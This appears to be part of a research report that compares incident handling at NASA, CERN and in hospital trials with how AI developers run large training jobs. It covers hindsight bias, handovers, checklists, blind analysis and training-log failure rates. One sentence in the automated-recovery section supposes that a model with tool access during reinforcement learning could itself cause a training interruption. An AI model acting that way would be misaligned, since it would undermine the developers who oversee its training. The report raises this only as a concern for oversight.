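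NASA classified Starliner's uncrewed first flight in 2019 as a "high-visibility close call" but gave the crewed flight no such label at the time (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew should return. Instead, NASA first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself, according to *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (Wattles, 2026). AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they classify incidents involving their own models.

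NASA's inspector general published the audit *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* on 30 June 2026. It attributes the 21-month delay before the classification partly to ambiguous rules on reporting mishaps. The auditors also found that Boeing's long experience had made NASA overconfident and that NASA had accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA did not use its limited contractual rights to see data on failures in Boeing's flight simulator training. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reports that NASA agreed to all six recommendations, which include withholding payments until Starliner is certified and writing clearer rules for classifying mishaps.

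In September 2026, NASA planned to fly Starliner with only cargo by December and with astronauts no earlier than 2028, after further redesign, according to the Associated Press' *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

### Who knew what

Of the four accidents, the one at the LHC comes closest to having been caused by a lack of knowledge. In the other three, somebody recognised a danger beforehand, although important facts were missing.

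| Case | What people knew beforehand | What they did not know | Why the checks did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | Nobody had recognised the fault, though sensors had recorded warming | That a connection was bad and a leak could be so large | Experts had not looked for this fault, and the relief discs were too small |
| Challenger | Engineers feared that cold would weaken the seal | Exactly how the seal would behave near freezing | Managers reversed the advice and did not pass on the dispute |
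| Columbia | Engineers knew that foam had hit the wing | Whether it had made a hole | Managers did not pursue the requests for pictures |
| Starliner | NASA and Boeing knew of earlier thruster failures | The root cause of the failures | NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight |

CERN could fix its problem mostly with better sensors, stronger hardware and a more pessimistic worst-case scenario. An independent official with the power to stop the test would probably have let it go ahead, because they would have had no more information than the engineers. Such an official might have stopped the Challenger launch if the engineers could have reached them that evening.

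Columbia falls between the two, because the engineers did not have the answer but knew how to get it. A picture of the wing would have cost very little compared with the shuttle. A right to demand more information would have been more useful than a right to stop the mission, because the shuttle was already in orbit.

In all three NASA cases, people who were worried felt they had to prove the danger. Thiokol's engineers had to show that cold would make the seal fail, Columbia's engineers had to show that they needed pictures, and Starliner's critics thought they had to prove the capsule unsafe. Officially requiring proof of safety instead helps only if managers don't count a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This requirement also has a drawback, because almost any complex machine has some part that nobody can prove safe.

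### Hindsight and the missing cases

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving volunteers short historical accounts. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when they tried to answer as if they did not know it. Accident investigators know the outcome, so a memo about a part that later failed can look to them like an obvious warning, even if it was one of hundreds on somebody's desk at the time.

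Much of the evidence on the shuttle accidents, however, dates from before the shuttles were lost. Ray's objections date from the 1970s, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the evening before, and the requests for pictures came while Columbia was in orbit. Hindsight can make these warnings look clearer than they were, but it cannot have created them. The Starliner interviews are more open to hindsight, because people were recalling heated arguments months later and knew that the thrusters had failed again on the way down. Isaacman was also judging decisions that NASA made under an earlier administrator. But the capsule's safe landing could just as easily have led people to play down their earlier fears.

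A harder problem is that investigators mostly study failures. To know whether a habit is dangerous, we need to compare how often accidents happen with and without it. Accident reports show only how often the habit preceded an accident. Suppose that 90 percent of large space projects accept some anomaly they do not understand. Even if this were harmless, the chance of finding it in all three of three accidents would be 0.9³, or 73 percent. If only 20 percent of projects did so, the chance would be less than 1 percent, and the same finding would be strong evidence that the habit is dangerous.

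The shuttle program often accepted departures from its design requirements. By 2003 NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Very few of these items caused a disaster. Foam came off on most flights, and the shuttle flew 87 successful missions between Challenger and Columbia. The Artemis II heat shield also departed from its designers' intentions, and it protected the crew. An investigator could not have told from the waivers alone which one would matter in the next accident.

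The Columbia board faced this problem itself. In a chapter of its *Report Volume I* (2003) on matters not directly related to the accident, it listed further "weak signals" that might point to future trouble. A thorough search of any large organisation is likely to find weaknesses, whether or not it has just had an accident. Gehman also acknowledged that the report concentrated on NASA's faults. He said a report on all the good things NASA does would have been thicker, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

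The objection is weaker against findings about physical causes. The foam test showed that foam could break a wing panel, and the heat measurements at the LHC gave the resistance of the faulty connection. Neither result depended on how other flights or connections had fared. The objection is also weaker against findings of a specific break in communication. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol had objected, and telling them would have taken one phone call. But claims about culture depend much more on comparison. Other NASA programs may have had shouting in meetings and constant schedule pressure without a comparable failure, and none of the investigations measured how many did.

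The record after each reform is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but if the risk had stayed at one in 100 per flight, the chance of 22 successes would have been 0.99²², or about 80 percent. NASA also changed the tank, the inspections and the organisation together, so even a longer record would not have shown how much the independent authority contributed.

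Records that include uneventful cases give a better basis for judging a practice. CERN's reviews of beam dumps include the great majority, which cause no damage. If reviewers find a suspicious reading after one dump, they can check how often the same reading appeared when nothing was wrong. Thiokol's engineers needed that comparison on the evening before Challenger's launch, and the data for it existed.

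## What field studies and trials say about these practices

Diane Vaughan reconstructed NASA's routine decisions from records after an accident had drawn attention to them. Other sociologists have studied research teams that had no accident, sometimes for more than a decade, although each study usually covered only one or two teams. Researchers have measured outcomes in thousands of cases through trials, but the trials most relevant to these practices took place in hospitals.

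### Why physicists accept collective work

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Karin Knorr Cetina compared high-energy physics with molecular biology after years of observing physicists at CERN and biologists in their laboratories. The biologists mostly ran their own projects and took personal credit for them. The physicists could not work that way, because nobody could build a detector alone or check everything behind a result. They published jointly, and anyone who gave a talk spoke for the whole experiment.

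*How Superorganisms Change*, an earlier paper by Knorr Cetina, describes what held these groups together. The institutes had no enforceable contract with one another and hardly any supervision, but physicists expected to work with the same people again on the next detector, so they had a strong reason to be reliable. Collaborations also found thesis topics for their members, let them present results in public and helped them get jobs. Members constantly told one another about the state of the equipment, measurements and simulations, and could often see which option was worth pursuing before any formal decision.

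In return, physicists gave up much of their individual recognition. A name on a list of thousands reveals little about what that person did, and Knorr Cetina calls some of the ways a collaboration absorbs its members "quite acid". Physicists who disliked this could move to fields where they worked more independently and perhaps earned more, so those who stayed at CERN may have been unusually willing to share credit. The incentive to be reliable also depended on experiments that lasted up to twenty years, and it is probably weaker in an industry where people often change employers.

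The two fields also handled failure differently, according to Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*. Physicists spent much of their time studying their own detector and wanted to understand a fault before moving on. When an experiment failed, biologists usually varied the procedure until it worked, often without finding out why. They could work this way because most of their experiments cost little to repeat. Engineers who treat loss spikes without knowing the cause act more like the biologists, even though their training runs are expensive.

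### Settling design disputes at ATLAS

ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups with rival designs, so its members had to choose between competing technologies for most parts of the detector. Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy reconstructed how they chose in *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (2014). They drew on the minutes of more than 300 meetings, about 128,000 archived emails, 108 interviews and 12 visits, most lasting a week. The minutes and emails were written during the disputes, so hindsight is less of a problem than it would be with interviews alone.

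The ATLAS collaboration set up a temporary review panel for the magnets and one for each of the three main detector systems. Each panel included advocates of the rival designs, neutral members from other parts of ATLAS and sometimes outside scientists. On the panel for the calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, each side presented its calculations and then received written "nasty questions" from the other side to answer at the next meeting. Anyone in ATLAS could read the documents and join in. The panel found that the two sides' simulations used different assumptions and were hard to compare, so it waited for prototype tests.

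The panel for the muon spectrometer, the outer part of the ATLAS detector, mostly listened to presentations. If someone repeated a question, its members pointed to the earlier answer. The ATLAS spokesperson warned in 1993 that people outside the panel did not know what it was doing. That December, the panel recommended a design with very little explanation, and the losing groups revolted. One physicist wrote that after years of work, the groups deserved at least one line on the weaknesses of their proposals. The recommended design was slightly better on paper, but the panel had overlooked production and installation problems that the rival groups had tried to solve. ATLAS rejected the recommendation and brought in an independent chair. By April 1994, the muon groups had agreed on a new design that used features of all three proposals.

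Unexpected technical problems later delayed 9 percent of the calorimeter group's design tasks and 14 percent of the muon group's, with average delays of 2.7 and 6.7 months. Tuertscher and colleagues also used software to estimate how much each group justified its choices, based on terms such as "because" and "therefore" in its documents. The calorimeter group scored much higher at first, and the muon group caught up after the revolt.

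Tuertscher and colleagues believe that having to justify a design taught each group about the others' equipment, which helped it notice problems early. They acknowledge that their comparison can't prove this. It covers only two groups, which built different equipment, and the muon group had to start again with a new design. Also, the database of delays began in 1997, when the muon group was already justifying its choices about as thoroughly as the calorimeter group, so the explanation works only if the weak debate of 1993 still had effects several years later.

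A case from the ATLAS experiment makes it more plausible that sharing knowledge across teams helps catch design problems. Engineers wanted to cool the inner detector with binary ice, a slurry of ice and liquid, because it removes heat very well. Scientists from other parts of ATLAS knew enough about the plan to point out that it could harm their own systems. The reviewers then took the risk of water leaks more seriously and proposed a different cooling system.

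The physicists accepted this procedure partly because nobody could impose a decision, and a group that felt cheated could leave with its staff and money. A fair hearing gave the losers a reason to stay. But several panels took one or two years to reach a recommendation, and a senior scientist who strongly supported the process called it "very costly". A company's managers can choose a design themselves, so they would accept such a delay only if they expected the debate to reveal mistakes. The procedure makes most sense for choices that are hard to reverse, as in ATLAS, where replacing an installed part was extremely difficult.

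### Two spacecraft teams

Janet Vertesi's *Shaping Science* compares two NASA missions of the early 2000s, one with rovers on Mars and the other with an orbiter at Saturn. Vertesi wrote it after a decade of fieldwork with the agency's robotic spacecraft teams.

The rover scientists worked as a single group under one leader. They discussed the next day's plan until everyone could accept it, and the meeting's chair asked whether people were happy with it before the team sent the commands. All members could use data from every instrument. The other team had a matrix structure, which slides from the National Academies describe as largely autonomous instrument teams with planning groups that cut across them. Its early leaders let these groups, rather than an executive team, set priorities. The instrument teams bargained for the spacecraft's time, and each controlled its own data.

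The two arrangements went with different kinds of science. The rover team often used several instruments on the same rock and combined the readings into one interpretation. The orbiter's scientists produced many separate datasets, which covered a wider range of questions but were harder to combine. Vertesi (2021) argued in a talk on the research that a team's structure and culture have lasting effects on its questions, its data and its members' careers.

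Scientists on both missions had good reason to accept the rules because nobody could use the spacecraft without the others' cooperation. They spent many hours in meetings to reach agreement. A rover scientist with an unusual idea had to persuade the whole group or give it up. An instrument team on the orbiter could pursue its own interests but had to trade for every observation.

The hardware may explain part of the contrast. The orbiter's instruments were fixed to its body, so the whole spacecraft had to turn to point one of them, and one team's observation often prevented another's. A rover could stop beside a rock and examine it with one instrument after another. Two missions aren't enough to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the hardware. Still, when several groups need the same equipment, such as a computing cluster, the rules for sharing scarce time on it probably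 influence what they learn.

### Shift handovers

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handover techniques at NASA's Johnson Space Center, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They reused notes they had made for other projects during 422 hours of observation, and found 19 of the techniques in use in at least one of the workplaces.

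A field study observed 16 handovers in space shuttle mission control. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary, and the incoming one read the recent log entries before they talked face to face for about ten minutes. They then worked side by side for the rest of the hour their shifts overlapped. Controllers could hear other people's briefings to the flight director over the audio system, so they had a chance to notice misunderstandings. Outgoing controllers also passed on their team's opinions. One explained why a leaking power unit should be off during the return to Earth, so that the next controller could defend this view if someone reopened the question.

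A handover also brings in somebody with a fresh view. In the 16 conversations, incoming controllers asked 75 questions, eight of which checked for possible errors, for example by asking whether a colleague knew something for certain. When nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit, the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours.

Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these techniques prevents errors. They had taken much of their list from earlier research in the same control room, so they were likely to find the techniques there. They saw no one repeat information back to check it or go through the topics in a fixed order. Ten years later, the best-known trial of hospital handovers tested a program that included both practices.

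The program, I-PASS, takes its name from five steps: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports results from children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised for another hour and received feedback from senior doctors.

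The hospitals introduced the program in three waves, and researchers counted errors for six months before and six months after, at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

These figures are more convincing because the doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it had happened before or after the change, and because unpreventable harm, which a better handover should not affect, stayed about the same. But the researchers did not assign hospitals to the program at random, and the nurses who looked for incidents knew which period they were in.

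The results also varied by hospital and type of error. At one hospital, errors fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would have been about 17 percent instead of 23. Three hospitals had no significant reduction, although handovers improved at all nine. Medication errors, the most common type, hardly changed, while errors in taking a patient's history and examining them dropped from 43 to zero. Better handovers alone seem unlikely to have eliminated a whole type of error, so staff may also have recorded errors differently.

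The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) reported on a larger test at 32 hospitals, with adults as well as children. Reported harm related to handovers fell by 47 percent. This figure is less reliable than the smaller one from the nine hospitals because junior doctors reported the incidents themselves and knew about the program.

Handovers seem easier to improve than patients' health. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* reports that staff at one surgical department named the sickest patients at the start of 4 percent of handovers before a reform and 99 percent afterwards. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions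 or several complications. Such events have many causes, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

The I-PASS results are good evidence that structured handovers can reduce errors where people previously had no standard method. The effect could be smaller in a control room. Patterson and colleagues point out that hospital staff lack displays that show the overall state at a glance, so they have to pass on more by word of mouth. Engineers on a training run can see the loss and the state of the machines on a screen, but they would still need to tell the next shift why they changed a setting and what they suspect is wrong.

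### Surgical checklists

Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the first multi-hospital study of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in 2009. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting instruments and sponges. Eight hospitals took part, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent.

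In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a surgical checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the earlier study. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which rules out anything close to a halving but not a smaller benefit. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

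The hospitals in the first study and those in Ontario probably used the checklist differently. The first group had volunteered, and local leaders trained the staff while researchers collected data on the spot. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all reported using it in more than 90 percent of operations, but a completed form does not prove that the team stopped and talked. Even in the first study, teams took all six basic safety measures in only 57 percent of operations after the change, up from 34 percent.

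The hospitals' starting points also differed. In the first study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been due to chance. The clear reduction in deaths came from the poorer countries, where patients were at greater risk and hospitals probably had more to gain. The Ontario data on complications also came from administrative records, which miss many of them. This may explain why the Ontario study found little change in complications, but not why it found so little change in deaths.

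The first study may also have overestimated the effect, because the staff knew that researchers were watching and other things may have improved at the same time. A trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, dealt with part of this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, while the drop in deaths was not statistically significant. Checklists therefore probably prevent complications when staff use them properly, even in a rich country. The Ontario results suggest that merely requiring them achieves much less.

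Checklists are much easier to write for surgery than for large pretraining runs. Hospitals perform similar operations thousands of times and know which steps people forget, whereas these runs are far rarer and differ from one another. A pretraining checklist would be easier to write for frequent tasks, such as restarting after a crash, than for judging an unfamiliar change in the model.

### Blind analysis

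Physicists also try to protect their conclusions from their own expectations. In a blind analysis, they decide how to select and process the data before they can see the result. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case in which Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, and Dunnington did not measure that angle accurately until he had completed the rest of the analysis.

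According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, results become biased because people look for mistakes when a result disagrees with what they expect, and stop when it agrees. Suppose the accepted value of a quantity is 9 but the true value is 10. A team's analysis contains two mistakes, one that adds 1 to the result and one that subtracts 1, so they cancel out and the team first gets 10. Because this disagrees with the accepted value, the team looks for mistakes. If it finds and fixes the one that adds 1 first, it gets 9 and stops looking, which leaves the other mistake in the analysis.

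For example, a team might get a first result of 10 when the accepted value is 9. The correct value is also 10, because the team has made two mistakes that cancel out, one that adds 1 and one that subtracts 1. The result disagrees with the accepted value, so the team starts looking for mistakes. If it first finds the one that adds 1, the corrected result is 9, which looks right, and the search ends. If it first finds the one that subtracts 1, the result becomes 11, so the team keeps looking, finds the other mistake and gets 10. If both orders are equally likely, half of such teams will publish 9 and half will publish 10. Even though nobody has cheated, their average is 9.5, halfway between the correct value and the accepted one.

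To prevent this, software can add a secret number, such as 3.7, to the result. The team then sees 13.7 and cannot tell whether the real result agrees with the accepted value. It has to keep checking until it trusts the method, which makes it more likely to find both mistakes. It then removes the secret number and publishes 10.

Physicists can use a secret number to blind a measurement. In a search for a new particle, they can instead hide the part of the data where the particle should appear, or develop the whole method on simulated data. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that the collaboration must agree in advance to accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception for changes it would be stupid not to make, for instance if every dark matter candidate had appeared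 at midnight on the first Saturday of a month.

The same paper describes how blind analysis entered particle physics. Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections to its data and chosen which runs to include. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. The method later became common at the B factories, two experiments in the United States and Japan, according to *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014).

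Evidence of how much bias blind analysis prevents is mostly indirect. Some published values have drifted over the years in small steps, as if each team had stayed close to the previous result. Several measurements from two accelerators in the 1990s also agreed with theory more closely than their stated uncertainties would suggest. But *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) points out that some well-known jumps in published values coincided with much more accurate techniques, so old equipment may have caused the earlier errors. No trial has compared the errors of similar teams analysing the same experiments with and without blinding.

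Blinding also has drawbacks. A blind analysis usually takes longer, and faults in the equipment can be harder to find because physicists cannot examine all the data. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that blinding is poorly suited to many searches for new phenomena. Physicists have to know where the interesting part of the data is to hide it, and an unexpected signal could be anywhere.

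Blind analysis is most useful when people can state the question in advance and have a stake in the answer. An AI developer testing a finished checkpoint for a dangerous ability meets both conditions, and it could fix the test and the threshold before anyone sees a score. Engineers watching the run for faults can't state the question in advance, because they don't know what the next fault will look like, so they need to see as much as possible.

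## What published training logs show

AI developers have published a few complete logbooks of training runs and a larger number of engineering papers. These sources cover 2021 to 2026. Over that period, engineers went from restarting failed jobs by hand to leaving most restarts to software.

### OPT-175B, a run restarted by hand

Between November 2021 and January 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 graphics processors (GPUs). The on-call engineers kept a logbook, which Meta later released. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, gives its length as 114 pages and quotes some of the entries. Many are short notes about broken machines, and in one, an engineer warns that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

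Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the project in a talk in December 2022. According to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a team of five had three months and about 1,000 processors. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, and they discovered a bug in the code that divided the model's calculations among the processors. They had no formal process for planning experiments and made most decisions by debating among themselves.

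*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in about two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines, and estimated from this that the job restarted automatically another 70 times or more. If the run needed 33 days of computing and took about 60, the cluster made useful progress a little more than half of the time.

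The team also changed settings during the run. When the loss rose and did not come back down, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Early on, they reduced the cap on the size of each step's correction from 1.0 to 0.3. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled, so they switched back.

The engineers wrote down why they had changed a setting or stopped a run early, which gave some context for later decisions. The loss curves show the effects of these changes but not the reasons for them. Shuttle controllers passed on the same kind of reasoning at handovers.

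### Failures on larger clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger Meta run, on 16,384 processors. Over 54 days, pretraining of the biggest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update software, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Yet the job made useful progress more than 90 percent of the time, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

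The cluster ran 16,384 processors for 54 days, or about 21.2 million processor-hours, and had 419 unexpected interruptions. That is one interruption per 50,700 processor-hours, or one every 3.1 hours for the whole cluster. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 100,000 processors would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

Meta has since trained on clusters of about that size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes, which is more often than the simple calculation predicted.

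| Meta run | Processors | Time between failures | Processor-hours per failure | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 14 hours | 14,000 | about 55% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | over 90% |
| A later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Very large cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44%, or 80% with a new recovery method |

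The rows are only roughly comparable. The OPT-175B figures include only hardware failures, and the figures for the 32,000-processor job assume eight processors per server. Reliability per processor improved over the first three rows and then got worse. At the rate of the 32,000-processor job, a cluster of 100,000 would have failed only once every 50 minutes. Very large clusters depend on more shared equipment, such as network links between buildings, which may partly explain the decline.

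### Why software took over from the crew

In most large training jobs, all processors work in step, so one fault stops all of them. At 100,000 processors, Meta's engineers had reduced recovery to about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time. A larger crew could not have shortened much of the delay, because it was computer time, including about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 processors.

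Engineers are also slow to diagnose failures compared with the time between them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stalled job at the Chinese technology company that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. That is five times as long as Meta's largest jobs ran between failures. At the price in the OPT-175B logbook, roughly $2.50 per processor-hour, an idle cluster of 100,000 processors would cost about $250,000 an hour.

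Small projects can still handle hardware failures by hand. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project that trained on 480 processors. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run of that size would have a failure about every four days, and the paper reports hardware trouble almost every week. The engineers kept four spare machines in addition to the 60 in use, swapped one in when necessary and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also describes submitting a new job by hand after every failure, on a cluster so new that faulty processors were especially likely.

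On large clusters, engineers write the recovery procedure in advance and software carries it out. *SCOUT* (2026) divides the procedure into saving checkpoints, diagnosing the fault and restarting. A restart can clear many software errors, but engineers or software must replace or exclude faulty hardware, so the diagnosis determines what to do next.

The first stage amounts to calculating how often to save. Suppose a save takes *C* seconds, the job fails every *M* seconds on average, and the team saves every *T* seconds. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds *T*/(2*M*). The total is lowest when the two shares are equal, at *T* = √(2*CM*). With Argonne's 24-second save and a failure every three hours, *T* is √(2 × 24 × 10,800), or 720 seconds. With a save every 12 minutes, saving and lost work would together take up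 about 7 percent of the time, not counting restarts.

The Young–Daly formula estimates how often to save a training run so that the least time is lost to saving and to repeating work after failures. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team training Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion weights, used the formula to choose an interval of 250 steps between saves. Teams can also save in the background while training continues. At Argonne, this reduced the pause for each save from 24 to 5 seconds, but a first version crashed the job because too many machines were writing over the network that the training needed.

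Foreman describes how Argonne automated the other two stages. If a job produces no output for a set time, a program stops it. A second program searches the log for the faulty machine and replaces it with a spare. The team reserves 522 machines for a run that needs 512. A third layer submits the job again when the supercomputer's time limit expires. If two attempts in a row fail before completing a single training step, the software stops trying, because the settings are probably wrong.

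One evening in May 2026, an Argonne training run stopped producing output after step 37, though no machine had reported an error. After 30 minutes, one program killed the job. A second program had no error message to guide it, so it replaced one machine without knowing whether that machine had caused the problem. Training restarted four seconds after the job was killed. The run had reached step 296 when its allotted time ran out about 20 minutes later, and no engineer had intervened.

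This served Argonne's purpose, since Foreman advises engineers to recover with little lost work instead of trying to prevent failures. But the software did not determine why the job had stopped, and the machine it removed may have been fine. After a beam dump, the LHC cannot restart without a signed analysis. Skipping that analysis is reasonable if a restart can only waste computing time. It is harder to justify in the reinforcement learning stage, when a model with access to tools could have caused the interruption.

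Meta's engineers removed the need to stop the whole job when a machine fails. They divided the cluster into groups of several thousand processors, each with its own copy of the model. The failed machine's group drops out while the others continue, then copies the current weights from neighbouring groups and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 processors, the pause fell from ten minutes to three, and useful training time rose from 44 to 80 percent. The evidence that this method doesn't harm the model is weaker, because the engineers tested its effect on training with only 256 processors.

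At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 600,000 processors would have a failure every five minutes, so it would need to keep training through failures. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving groups of machines overlapping portions of the data, so that other groups can cover for a machine that fails. In simulations, training at that size took 40 to 50 percent less time than with ordinary duplication.

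### The faults left for people

As in detector control rooms, automation handles the common faults and people deal with the unusual ones. On Meta's job with 32,000 processors, the hardest faults were numerical errors, in which a chip calculates wrongly without reporting a fault. These errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers identified the machine that held them and tested it. They also wrote a tool that repeats the same training steps on different machines and checks that the results are identical.

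Such errors can spread before anyone notices, because the processors constantly combine their results. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. They usually isolate a suspect group of machines quickly, even if most of them are healthy, and look for the exact cause later.

Meta had an automatic tool for finding the server responsible when a job stalled. To test it, engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of processors. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. The test resembled the simulations that NASA's trainers used to surprise flight controllers, though here the engineers chose the faults and knew the answers.

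### Changing a run while it is under way

Some interruptions are deliberate. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in all of ByteDance's language model training over three months and found that 17 percent (9,582) were manual restarts to change code or data. They call training "akin to a scientific experiment". Engineers keep improving the code during a run because some problems appear only at full scale, and different stages need different data and settings.

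Changing the code during a training run makes faults harder to diagnose, because a crash just after an update could come from either the new code or a machine. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, engineers traced 62 crashes with the same memory error to their own code in 41 cases and to the infrastructure in 21. ByteDance therefore built a quick way to return to the previous version of the code. It also holds back less urgent changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. After a manual restart, engineers sometimes repeat a few earlier steps to check that the loss is exactly the same as before.

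Meta changed Llama 3's training data during the run, adding more mathematics and non-English text and reducing the share of material later found to be lower quality. It also increased the length of the passages the model could handle from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, a procedure more like CERN's intensity steps. The team moved to the next length only when the model had fully regained its performance on short passages and could find every hidden item in texts of the current length. Both conditions concerned the model's usefulness, but a developer could add a safety test at each stage.

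The Apertus project ran into several technical problems as it scaled up training, which used up to 4,096 processors on a public supercomputer shared with other scientists. Pretraining ran between March and August 2025, and the largest model took about three months. Early on, training speed varied greatly and restarts were frequent. The causes included slow shared storage, incompatible versions of network software, and an operating system flaw. Programmers had fixed the flaw in 2022, but the newest version approved for the supercomputer still contained it.

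Some of these faults would have been very hard to find in small tests. During Apertus's reinforcement learning stage, two programs on the same machine sometimes conflicted because they had randomly chosen the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6 percent in a small test. With 256 machines, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or about 79 percent, close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues give. A team that starts with a few machines and adds more in steps is more likely to notice such a fault before using the whole cluster.

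The Swiss centre added its own checks. A machine could join a job only if at least 90 percent of its processors' memory was available, and screens around the offices showed the run's progress against its deadlines. But researchers could keep changing the design until each phase began, often while engineers were still solving technical problems. Coles and colleagues say that this made schedules hard to estimate, and that sudden slowdowns put staff under acute stress as publication deadlines approached.

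Apertus also caused a problem before training started, when its web crawlers sent so many requests that internet providers mistook them for an attack. If the providers had blocked the supercomputing centre's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed. The centre has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

### A loss spike from detection to record

Loss spikes require more judgement than broken machines, because engineers have to decide whether anything is wrong. They first need a rule for telling a spike from ordinary variation. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the K2 team, compared each loss value with the median over roughly the last 1 percent of the training period. A few extreme values barely move a median, so a sudden jump stands out. The rule immediately caught a severe spike at around step 464,000.

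The next decision is whether to intervene. *COPUS* (2026) notes that Google's PaLM team went back about 100 steps for each of roughly 20 spikes. Newer projects let training continue through narrow spikes, from which the model recovers on its own, and return to a checkpoint only for wide ones.

A 2025 retrospective from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, describes frequent spikes in the loss during the first 70,000 steps of training a model with 32 billion weights. The loss recovered quickly each time, and the model was well ahead of the team's other test models for the same amount of computing. Some outside researchers who followed the run online called it doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable. The team continued the run but added more measurements.

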